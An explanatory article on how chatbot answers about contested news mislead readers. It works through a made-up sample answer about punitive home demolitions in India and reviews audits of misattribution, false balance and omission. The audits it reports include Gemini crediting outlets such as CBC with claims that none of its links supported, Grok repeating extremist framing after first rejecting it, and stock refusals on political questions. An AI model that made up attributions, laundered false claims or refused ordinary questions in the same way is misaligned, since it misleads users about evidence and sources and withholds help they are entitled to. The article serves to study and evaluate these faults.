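# Balance and vague attribution in chatbot answers: how neutral wording misleads and how to check it

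## How a neutral-sounding answer can mislead

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions about current affairs in a few sentences, usually with numbered links to web pages. On contested subjects, they often describe an event, report that "supporters" see it one way and "critics" another, and add that the matter remains controversial. The wording is calm and neutral, but it can still give readers a wrong picture of the dispute because it doesn't show who holds each view, why they hold it, or what a court has already decided.

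Both-sides framing means presenting a question as a dispute between two camps, whether or not the evidence or the law is divided. It can be fair, since many questions do divide people into two camps with serious reasons on each side. False balance, which is always a fault, means giving positions similar weight when the evidence for them is very unequal.

Estimates of how many people get their news from such answers depend on how a survey asks. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in nine countries. In the six countries with older figures, 9% of respondents use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* by Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report. The Reuters Institute's separate Digital News Report put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. The figures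 are much higher in *News Report 2026* (2026), published in September by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In that survey, 21% of UK adults, and 37% of those aged 25 to 34, reported using AI tools for news. Part of the gap probably comes from the questionnaire, since Ofcom asks about the past month and encourages people to count news they merely came across. Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and had never asked about AI before, according to Ponsford (2026) in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 21%.

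These figures probably understate the relevant audience, because someone who asks a chatbot why officials in India are bulldozing houses may not think of that as "using AI for news". Simon reports that in the nine-country survey, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, and 57% had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine, many without looking for one. Most users (64%) gave speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, and 21% gave reliability, though those who rely on the answers mostly trust them. Most people therefore read only the answer, since, as Ponsford notes, very few go on from AI answers to the original sources.

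### How a chatbot makes a sourced answer

Companies connect their language models to a search engine to produce answers with links. Google's developer documentation describes the steps. The model first assesses whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it generates one or more search queries, and these, rather than the user's own words, determine the search results. The model then processes the results and writes its text, which the software returns with annotations containing the links.

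Google's own example is a question about who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and writes two sentences, one giving the result of the final and one on Spain's record number of titles. Two annotations link characters 0 to 56 to a page at Al Jazeera and characters 57 to 124 to a page at UEFA, the European football federation. Each annotation holds a web address, a title and the two positions in the text. The Al Jazeera title is just "aljazeera.com", so a reader who sees only the label learns the site but not the article. The annotations are separate from the prose and have no field for the speaker of a claim, and the format doesn't require an outlet named in the prose to match the linked address.

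The model may also have received very little of the page. Amazon's search tool gives the model a title, an address and a snippet of content for each result. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it, but OpenAI also caps the amount of result text that a search run returns unless the developer lifts the limit. If a long article on a demolition mentions a court order in its twentieth paragraph, that paragraph can affect the answer only if the extract includes it.

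An answer's choice of links can also mislead, and so can their numbering. OpenAI's inline citations show only what it calls "the most relevant references". Developers can request the full list of pages consulted, which is often longer. In xAI's chatbot Grok, a source cited again later in the answer keeps its original number. If a "1" follows two different sentences, both links open the same page, and that page has to support both sentences.

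### Why the outlet in the prose and the page behind the link can differ

The simplest case is second-hand reporting. A news site summarises a BBC investigation, the search returns the summary, and the model writes "according to the BBC" with a link to the news site. The sentence may be true, but the link leads to someone else's account of what the BBC found.

Access is another cause. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked each one 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reporting in six regional services. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of answers, the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini in none. The researchers attribute the low rates largely to law and licensing. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to fetch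 its pages and has threatened to sue companies that scrape them anyway, so chatbots from companies that comply link to other sources. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the audit, so the percentages will have changed, but improving a model does not give it access to pages its maker has agreed not to fetch.

This kind of substitution can change an answer's content as well as which source gets credit. Of the 1,497 wrong answers in the audit, 32.7% occurred because a model answered from a source on the same theme that contained different facts. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. Every model was least accurate on questions from the Hindi service, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% for each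 of the other five services. The site chatbots cited most often for Hindi questions was the English Wikipedia. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have increased the use of English sources. Even so, when a chatbot answers a question about India, its search may miss the local reporting that has the names, orders and dates.

The wording of the user's request may also contribute to this. People sometimes ask for a particular outlet, and a model can repeat its name without finding the page. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European public broadcasters and the BBC, records a case in which Gemini credited an answer to NPR, the American public broadcaster, although none of the eleven links below it led to NPR.

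### A sample answer

The answer below and the three sources it links to are made up, and no chatbot wrote the answer. Its subject is real, though. Officials in India have punished people accused of crimes by demolishing their homes.

1. "According to the BBC and other outlets, Indian authorities have demolished properties in several states. [1]"
2. "Supporters say the demolitions deter crime and enforce planning law. [2][3]"
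3. "Critics argue that they target Muslims."
4. "The practice remains controversial and its legality is debated. [1]"

The answer has four possible faults. It uses vague attribution, which means crediting a claim to an unnamed group, or to an outlet without naming the speaker, document or article. Examples are "supporters", "critics" and "the BBC and other outlets". It also gives positions without arguments, offering no figure, case or reasoning for either the view that demolitions deter crime or the view that they target Muslims. It may have a material omission, which is a missing fact or view that would change what a reasonable reader concludes. The obvious candidate is the Supreme Court of India's 2024 ruling against demolition as a punishment. Finally, it may contain an unsupported citation. Its fourth sentence makes a statement about legality but cites the same page as the first, and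 a page that only records demolitions would not support that statement.

Here, "support" means that the cited source states the claim or clearly implies it. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence often contains several. The second sentence of the sample has at least two, one about crime and one about planning law. The page at link 2 could support the claim about crime but contain nothing about planning law.

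### Why every sentence can be defensible

If somebody complains about the sample answer, its defender can justify nearly every sentence individually. Authorities have demolished properties in several states, and the BBC has reported on it. Some supporters do make the two arguments in the second sentence, some critics do make the charge in the third, and the practice is controversial.

The defence works because it takes less to make an attributed claim true. "Supporters say that demolitions deter crime" is true if some supporters say so, even if demolitions have no effect on crime. "Controversial" requires even less, since one loud objection is enough. Lawyers keep debating points that courts have settled, so "its legality is debated" can be true both before a ruling and for years afterwards, and a reader can't learn from it whether a court has ruled.

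The answer misleads through what its sentences imply together. A reader who knows nothing of the subject will probably infer that there are two camps of similar standing, that the facts are too unclear to favour either, and that Indian law has no answer yet. The answer states none of these things, so a fact-checker who marks each of its claims true or false will miss them. The fact-checker will also miss the court ruling, because the answer leaves it out.

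Real answers mislead in the same way, sometimes by omitting a single number. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the broadcasters' study, includes a ChatGPT answer saying that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. That is about 11%, which sounds reassuring. But according to the source ChatGPT cited, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to judge, and 25 out of 29 is about 86%. Both numbers in the answer came from the source, but omitting the 29 reverses the impression they give.

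The sample could have filled its worst gap without getting longer. Its last sentence uses nine words to say that people disagree, and "India's Supreme Court ruled against punitive demolitions in 2024" is also nine words. Every short answer leaves things out, and four sentences can reasonably omit the history of Indian planning law. Readers who want more can ask a follow-up question or open the links. But they have to suspect that something is missing before they ask for it, and a smooth, even-tempered summary gives them little reason to suspect that.

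### Tone, balance and accuracy

People who call an answer "neutral" may be referring to its tone, its accuracy or its balance. In the sample, replacing "demolished" with "flattened" would change the tone but not the facts. Replacing "several states" with "every state" would change the accuracy without making the tone less calm. Giving the critics a second argument and their own link would change the balance.

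The sample is less balanced than it sounds. It gives supporters ten words, two arguments and two links, but critics only six words, one argument and no link. The even tone makes this easy to miss, since "say" and "argue" are both mild verbs and each side has its own sentence. Evening up the word count would not be enough, because the weight each position deserves depends on the evidence and law behind it. If these are very unequal, two sentences of the same length create false balance.

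The EBU toolkit separates the three in much the same way. It puts factual errors under accuracy, and failure to convey the relative strength of opposing opinions under context, along with missing facts. Inappropriate or over-confident tone belongs to a separate group of operational problems. This is sensible for scoring answers, because a single mark for "neutrality" would let a good tone make up for a missing court ruling.

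### The order of the checks

Five checks cover the sample's faults, and they work best in this order:

1. Decide whether the question has two sides, and which part of it does.
2. Find out who holds each view.
3. See whether each side gets a real argument.
4. Look for legal and human facts that the answer leaves out.
5. Open each link and see whether the page supports the claim attached to it.

Checking whether there are two sides has to come first because the result changes what a good answer would look like. If a court has settled the point, a stronger argument for each side makes the answer worse. Names come before arguments because once readers know that "supporters" means a particular minister or state government, they can read a speech or court filing that usually contains the argument.

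Checking the links tests only the claims that the answer makes, though many readers would start there because links are the most visible part of the answer and the easiest to test. Even if all three linked pages in the sample supported their sentences word for word, the reader would still not know who the critics are or what the Supreme Court decided.

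## Deciding whether a question has two sides

Most contested questions contain several smaller ones, and often only some of these have two sides. Suppose the sample answer was a reply to "Is it right for Indian authorities to demolish the homes of people accused of crimes?" That question includes what officials have done, what Indian law allows, and what a state may fairly do to a suspect's family. A court can settle the legal part without settling the moral one. The sample's last sentence, "The practice remains controversial and its legality is debated", covers all three parts together, so a reader can't tell which are open.

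### Splitting the question

The first step is to write the question out as smaller ones that could each have their own answer, and the second is to ask what would settle each one. A smaller question is one of fact if a count, an observation or a document would settle it, and one of law if a statute or a court ruling would. If two people could agree on every fact and every ruling and still disagree about the answer, it is a question of values.

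The best sign that a question of fact is settled is agreement among people who work independently and have the skill to catch each other's mistakes. Whether dissenters have evidence on the particular point matters more than how many of them there are. A question can be open because the evidence conflicts or because nobody has collected any, and a good answer makes clear which.

The right balance depends on the kind of question. If a fact is settled, the answer should state it plainly and give the basis for it. If the reader is likely to meet the rejected view elsewhere, the answer should mention it and explain why it is rejected. If a fact is still open, the answer should give the main competing accounts, with space in proportion to the evidence for each. For a question of law, it should give the rule, the court and the date, then any current dispute about how far the rule reaches or whether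 officials obey it. The date matters because a single ruling or statute can change the law. Only questions of value call for balance in the usual sense, where the answer gives the best argument for each serious position and no verdict.

The last step is to put the parts back together and check that doubt about one hasn't spread to another. Biologists disagree about how fast species evolve, for instance, and an answer that confused this with whether they evolve at all would make a settled fact look open. It is also a mistake to let a fact decide a question of value. Even if researchers proved that demolitions cut crime, it would not follow that demolitions are right. A passage in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly proposes training models to separate empirical claims from value judgments, so that they avoid false equivalence without taking sides on values.

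### The sample question in parts

The question about demolitions splits into at least eight parts.

| Part of the question | Kind | What a fair answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Have authorities demolished the homes of people accused of crimes? | Settled fact | Yes, with places and dates |
| May they do so as a punishment? | Law | No, under the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling |
| May they demolish a building that breaks planning rules? | Law | Yes, if they follow the required procedure |
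| Did officials demolish a particular house as a punishment? | Fact, different for each house | The notice, the timing and the official reason |
| Do demolitions deter crime? | Open fact | Any crime figures, or a statement that supporters offer none |
| Do most of the demolished homes belong to Muslims? | Fact that someone can count | The count, who made it and what it covers |
| Do officials choose homes because the owners are Muslim? | Fact about motive, harder to prove | The evidence of intent and the officials' denial |
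| Should a family lose its home over one member's alleged crime? | Value | The best argument on each side |

The split exposes two problems that the sample's wording hides. First, the sentence about supporters combines an open question of fact, whether demolitions deter crime, with a legal justification based on planning rules. That justification fails for a particular house if the neighbours' buildings broke the same rule and are still standing. Second, "Critics argue that they target Muslims" could be a claim about numbers or about motive. A count of demolished homes could establish the claim about numbers without settling the question of motive.

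The table also helps prevent overcorrection. The 2024 ruling doesn't make every later demolition illegal. Officials may still remove unlawful buildings, and whether they used planning law as a pretext has to be judged case by case. An answer that replaced "its legality is debated" with "the demolitions are illegal" would still be misleading, because it would claim more certainty than the ruling supports.

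### How balance became a fault in journalism

For most of the twentieth century, American reporters treated balance as a safeguard. The political scientist Robert Entman wrote in 1989 that balance requires reporters to present the legitimate spokespeople of each side in a significant dispute and give both sides roughly equal attention. Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who study science journalism, pointed out in 1992 that reporters often lack the time and expertise to check a scientific claim, so they quote an opponent instead. A chatbot that writes four sentences from a few search extracts is in much the same position.

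*Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Of these, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Another 35.29% gave both views but stressed the human contribution, 5.88% presented only the human contribution, and 6.18% mainly cast doubt on it. The paper compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and concluded that giving the two views equal attention was a form of bias.

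The scientific position changed during those fifteen years. In 1990 the IPCC's scientists did not expect to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. In 1995 they found a discernible human influence on the climate, and in 2001 they judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. Giving both sides equal space was therefore a much smaller fault in 1990 than in 2002, and anyone checking for false balance has to consider what was known at the time of writing. False balance can also become less common. In a 2007 follow-up, Maxwell Boykoff found that US newspapers still diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 but did so less in 2005 and 2006, while British newspapers showed no major divergence.

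Britain's Ofcom Broadcasting Code requires "due impartiality". Ofcom explains that "due" means appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters need not give every view equal weight or time.

In *Bothsiderism*, the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey (2022) treat the underlying mistake as a distinct fallacy. Someone commits it by taking disagreement as evidence that the right response is to compromise, suspend judgment or keep the discussion going. They classify it as an error in reasoning about arguments, in which a person notices that people disagree and draws a conclusion about the subject without weighing their arguments. The sample's sentence "The practice remains controversial" invites readers to make this mistake.

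Disagreement is sometimes good evidence, though. If two competent engineers inspect a bridge and disagree about whether it is safe, a passer-by who knows nothing else should stay off it. The inference works because both engineers are qualified and have looked at the bridge. A reader who is told only that "critics" and "supporters" disagree can't tell whether either group is qualified or has examined the subject.

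### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, sorts questions in a similar way. Models should answer factual questions from reliable sources and stress the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should generally give context, including laws and social norms, without taking a stance, but they should call fundamental human rights violations such as slavery wrong. When there are several perspectives, a model should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", but if there is no valid opposing view, it should answer "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications".

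A view can be more widely accepted than the evidence warrants. If most voters in an Indian state believed that demolitions deter crime but no study supported the belief, OpenAI's rule would not determine how much space to give it. It helps to separate the question into fact and value, because the number of people who hold a view is a reason to include it on a question of value but adds little on a question of fact.

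One of OpenAI's approved examples closely resembles the sample answer. A user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and one acceptable reply calls the topic complex, credits an argument to "proponents" and another to "critics", and asks for the user's view. It leaves out the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions, although OpenAI lists laws among the context a model should give. The short reply is defensible because the user asked only for an opinion, but a model that answered the same way when someone wanted to understand the dispute would repeat the sample answer's faults.

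OpenAI also counts "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. This is close to material omission, but the word "deliberately" makes it narrower. A chatbot may leave out a court ruling because its search never found it, and the reader is then missing the same information as if the omission were deliberate. OpenAI has since revised the document, and the version of August 18, 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for questions such as "Why did India's Supreme Court allow the demolitions?", where the model has to correct the premise before answering.

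*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude should try to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and should stay accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics. It also says Claude should err on the side of balanced information on political questions and be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". These aims can conflict when a question is politically heated but factually settled. The word "rightly" suggests that accuracy should take priority, since a model that blurs facts to seem fair doesn't deserve a reputation for fairness.

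Anthropic and OpenAI both treat balance as a default that their business customers can change. Anthropic lets companies that build products on Claude turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Anyone testing an answer should therefore record both the app and the model that produced it.

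### What the US government requires

President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on July 23, 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

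In guidance issued on December 11, 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models. It also told them to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance covers what agencies buy, so it doesn't directly govern what the public reads in a chatbot.

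False balance on a settled fact would violate the truth-seeking principle because it misrepresents the evidence. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because people who disagree about race or gender often disagree about which statements are findings and which are dogma. The order's example of a dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion, comes from one side of American politics.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy that would apply to consumer chatbots. The agency based its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on a December 2025 order and took comments until July 31, 2026. The law firm Covington explains in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) that a company could break consumer law by steering answers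 toward undisclosed ideological or other objectives that conflict with users' expectations of accuracy. The FTC gives changes made under political pressure as one example. Errors from technical limits generally don't raise the same concern, and prominent disclosure may reduce a company's liability.

On that reading, the cause of an omission matters. The FTC might be concerned if a company secretly trained its chatbot to play down the Supreme Court ruling to please a government, but probably not if the chatbot's search missed the ruling.

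### How often chatbots treat settled matters as open

The most direct evidence comes from *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chatbots answer questions about conspiracy theories. In November 2024, the researchers put scripted questions, written in the voice of a casually curious person, to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, Grok-2 Mini and Grok's joking "Fun Mode", which they counted as a seventh chatbot. Five of the nine theories were old, such as the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and four concerned recent news, such as the claim that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton.

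Researchers coded each answer for ten features, including "bothsidesing rhetoric", which they defined as presenting conspiratorial alternatives as equal to authoritative information. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on where this occurred, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Trained readers can therefore identify false balance consistently, at least when they have a written definition and the cases are fairly clear.

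Both versions of Grok stood out for bothsidesing, and Fun Mode did it most. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Fun Mode joked that there was "evidence of smoke" and called the truth elusive. Perplexity was the most consistent at countering claims with facts and pointing to verified sources. Gemini often avoided the problem by not answering, and gave stock refusals to 36 questions, mainly on politics. The wording of the question made little difference. Chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, and were non-committal in 14% and 18% respectively. Leading questions may make the false claim easier to spot.

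The chatbots' answers varied greatly by subject. They were mostly non-committal about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, but even Fun Mode did not give both sides when asked about false claims of Israeli involvement in 9/11. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies build safeguards topic by topic and focus most on racism and national trauma.

The Kennedy result also shows why a question needs to be split into parts before deciding whether it has two sides. The researchers list the theory among the "comprehensively debunked" ones, but they also attribute the chatbots' answers to the many "genuinely open questions" about the killing. Both descriptions can be true of different parts of the subject. Official bodies have disagreed too. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives found a conspiracy probable, largely on acoustic evidence that a National Academy of Sciences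 panel rejected in 1982. An answer can set out this history without false balance, but listing the Mafia, the CIA and Lee Harvey Oswald as three possible culprits is falsely balanced.

Health questions offer a firmer standard because researchers can compare answers with medical evidence. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok for an audit published in *BMJ Open*. They asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five fields (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for 250 answers in total. They rated an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm, and they paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, reports in *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly"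 problematic* that 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic. The chatbots' references were on average 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

The 50% figure covers inaccuracy and incompleteness as well as false balance, so it isn't a rate of false balance. It probably also overstates how often these faults occur in everyday use, as the researchers acknowledge, because they designed the questions to push models toward misinformation. The results by question format are more informative. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. A list may create false balance by giving a proven treatment and an unproven one bullet points of the same size.

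Both audits used models that companies have since replaced. Vatndal, Setty and Jacob (2026) describe a more recent audit in *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots*. They work at Factiverse, a Norwegian company that sells claim-detection software. Factiverse ran the audit with Revontulet, a firm that tracks extremism. The subject was the attack of July 22, 2011, when a far-right extremist bombed government offices in Oslo and shot people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya, killing 77 in all. Revontulet's analysts wrote 104 prompts in English and 104 in Norwegian, ranging from plain factual questions to ones with hidden false premises. Factiverse gave them to nine chatbots and collected 5,616 responses, or three per prompt from each chatbot.

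Accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scoring highest and GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and a Llama 3.3 model scoring lowest. Most chatbots got the basic facts right and rejected the conspiracy theories. Several then undermined that rejection later in the same answer by crediting the theories with "legitimate concerns" or "valid grievances", which the researchers call "reject-then-launder". For example, Grok wrote that "nationalist perspectives correctly identify selective application of collective blame". Given the same prompt, Sonnet rejected the framing outright and restated that the attacker had killed 77 people, most of them teenagers.

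This kind of answer would pass a fact check, and perhaps a check of its opening verdict too. How many immigrants a country should admit is a question of value with serious positions on several sides, and a chatbot can set them out when somebody asks. The chatbot goes wrong when it brings those positions into an answer about a massacre, as if they gave some support to the theories it has just rejected.

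The scores call for some caution because two AI models graded the responses, one from xAI and one from OpenAI, and both companies also had chatbots in the test. The graders differed by as much as 17 percentage points, with the xAI model more lenient, so small gaps between chatbots mean little. The gap between 64% and 96% is large enough to take seriously. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, goes further and calls the pattern "a fundamental flaw in how LLMs process and reason through ideology" in its description of a webinar that Factiverse sponsored. The range of scores counts against that claim, since the best chatbot would be unlikely to score 96% if the flaw were fundamental to language models.

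Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", though the AI summaries above search results may warrant more caution, depending on the product. But *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that eleven leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in NewsGuard's latest quarterly check. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which has been asking chatbots neutrally worded questions since February, also found multiple errors, including Grok's statement that an AI-generated image of burning ambulances showed a real attack.

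These three tests measure whether a chatbot accepts a false claim, which is easier to score than whether it gives a weak claim too much space. *Preserving Historical Truth* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on contested historical events, comes closer to measuring the latter because it treats omission and selective emphasis as forms of revisionism. In its tests, models were mostly factual when given neutral prompts and much less so when asked for a revisionist account. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of how often current chatbots get the balance wrong on ordinary questions with a settled part and an open part, like the one about demolitions.

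### Who decides what is settled

A person or company has to decide which parts of a question are settled, and can get it wrong. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped three months later, as the theory of a laboratory origin was taken more seriously, and US intelligence agencies have since disagreed about where the virus came from. A popular chatbot with the same rule would have repeated the mistake in every conversation on the subject.

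In its comment on the FTC's proposal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argues that every AI system reflects subjective design choices at every stage, so there is no "unaltered" model for a regulator to restore. OpenAI is also wary of judging for everyone. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

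These are good reasons for modesty, but they don't support the both-sides answer. Giving two views one sentence each also assigns them a weight, and that weight also comes from somebody's design choices. OpenAI's worry is about morality, where holding back makes sense, and it doesn't apply to the question of whether a court has ruled.

An answer can give the weight of the evidence and its basis without calling the question settled. In early 2021, a chatbot could have written that investigators convened by the World Health Organization considered a laboratory accident an extremely unlikely origin of the COVID-19 virus, and that China had not given them all the raw data they wanted. That sentence is still true, whatever the origin turns out to be. Readers would have learned which way the experts leaned and why they might be wrong.

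For the same reason, the sample would be better if it named the Supreme Court and gave the date of its ruling instead of stating that "punitive demolitions are illegal". Readers could then look up the ruling and see from its date that something may have changed since.

Citing a court, panel or study still requires choosing one, and a bad choice can mislead readers. A government may control the court, or the panel may have a stake in its own conclusion. But readers can object to a named source, which they can't do if they are told only that opinions differ. Citing a source doesn't work for questions of value, because no evidence settles whether a family should lose its home for one member's alleged crime.

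## Checking who is said to hold each view

Once readers know which parts of a question are open, they can check whose views the answer reports. If the answer names someone, they can find out what that person knows and stands to gain, and whether the person really made the claim. For example, if a chatbot says that Uttar Pradesh's government told the Supreme Court it was enforcing planning law, readers can check what the government told the court and see whether the chatbot got it wrong.

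### Grades of attribution

The table lists four grades of attribution, from the easiest to check to the hardest, with examples about the demolitions in India.

| Attribution | Example | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Named speaker with a linked document | "Uttar Pradesh's government told the Supreme Court in June 2022 that it was enforcing planning law", with a link to the court filing | Who made the claim, when, to whom and in what words |
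| Described group with an example | "Muslim organisations, including Jamiat Ulama-i-Hind, have challenged the demolitions in court" | What the named organisation did, but not how many others agree with it |
| Outlet's name alone | "According to the BBC, the demolitions target Muslims" | Very little without searching the BBC's site for the right article |
| Unnamed group | "Critics say the demolitions target Muslims" | Nothing |

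Many attributions fall between these grades. If an answer names the speaker but links to a news report instead of the court filing, readers have to rely on the reporter's version of the wording, which is usually good enough. If it names only an outlet but links to the right article, readers can find the speaker there.

A high grade means only that readers can check who made a claim. A politician's false statement gets the top grade if the answer names the politician and links to the speech.

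Chatbots should also describe any little-known person they name, including any stake the person has in the matter. When the BBC asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity attributed a statement to a "commentator" who, the EBU toolkit notes, was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. "Commentator" may have been accurate, but it left out the family connection, which readers most needed to know.

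### Crediting an outlet with a view it only reported

A chatbot that summarises a news article may credit the outlet with a claim made by someone the article quotes. For example, Gemini wrote that "according to VRT NWS", a Belgian broadcaster's news service, the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. The EBU traced the remark to Tom Simonts, a financial economist whom VRT had quoted. Copilot made the same mistake when it credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", the German broadcaster ZDF's news service, with the finding that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The finding came from Clair Barnes, a climate researcher at Imperial College London.

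The first error made one economist's enthusiasm seem more authoritative by attributing it to a public broadcaster. The second made a scientific finding seem less reliable, because it was presented without crediting the scientist who could vouch for it. The broadcasters also object for their own sake, since a reader who thinks VRT admires Nvidia may stop trusting VRT to report on the company fairly.

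An outlet can be the right source, though. If BBC reporters counted demolished houses themselves, "according to the BBC" correctly attributes the count, and a newspaper's editorial gives the newspaper's own opinion. Readers can find the claim in the article and see whether the reporter makes it or quotes someone else.

A claim credited to several outlets may have less support than it seems to, because outlets often carry the same news agency's report. When Perplexity answered a question about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, it credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with articles that were almost entirely agency copy. Similarly, "the BBC and other outlets" could refer to a single source.

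Chatbots can attribute a view to an outlet that has published nothing on the subject. Perplexity found no information on the Georgian broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but it concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

### How the EBU and BBC tested chatbots

These examples come from a large study of how chatbots answer questions about the news, which the EBU and the BBC published on October 21, 2025, following a BBC study that February. Between May 24 and June 10, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and did not try to trick the chatbots.

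Before each question, the broadcasters asked the chatbot to use their own material, as in "Use NPR sources where possible." Many of them normally block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without being told which chatbot had written each one. They recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues in each of five areas: accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", which means adding a slant that the cited source doesn't have. A significant issue in accuracy, for instance, was one that could materially mislead the reader. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue.

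The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Sourcing issues included claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. Significant accuracy issues appeared in 20% of answers, and significant context issues in 14%.

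Much of the 31% sourcing figure comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the EBU's counts give about 18% for the other three together. The 31% therefore averages one very poor result with three moderate ones, so it is not a good estimate for any one of the four chatbots.

The ratings also depended on who was rating. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences between languages may explain part of this range, but the EBU acknowledges that some journalists probably rated more strictly than others, despite shared training materials. The study gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they want AI companies to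 credit and link to their work. This interest is a reason for caution about borderline ratings, but it matters less for simple facts such as whether an answer contained a link.

### What the study found about attribution

Chatbots sometimes write "sources such as RTBF say" or "according to RTVE and other sources", then link to a different organisation or give no link at all. The journalists found incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other chatbot's. Gemini also gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers.

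In one answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited CBC three times. It wrote that "CBC News reports highlight" the role of climate change, introduced a list of causes as "according to CBC News", and then wrote that "CBC News emphasizes" the same point. None of the answer's five links led to CBC. CBC journalists could find the statements in their own coverage only in interviews with experts.

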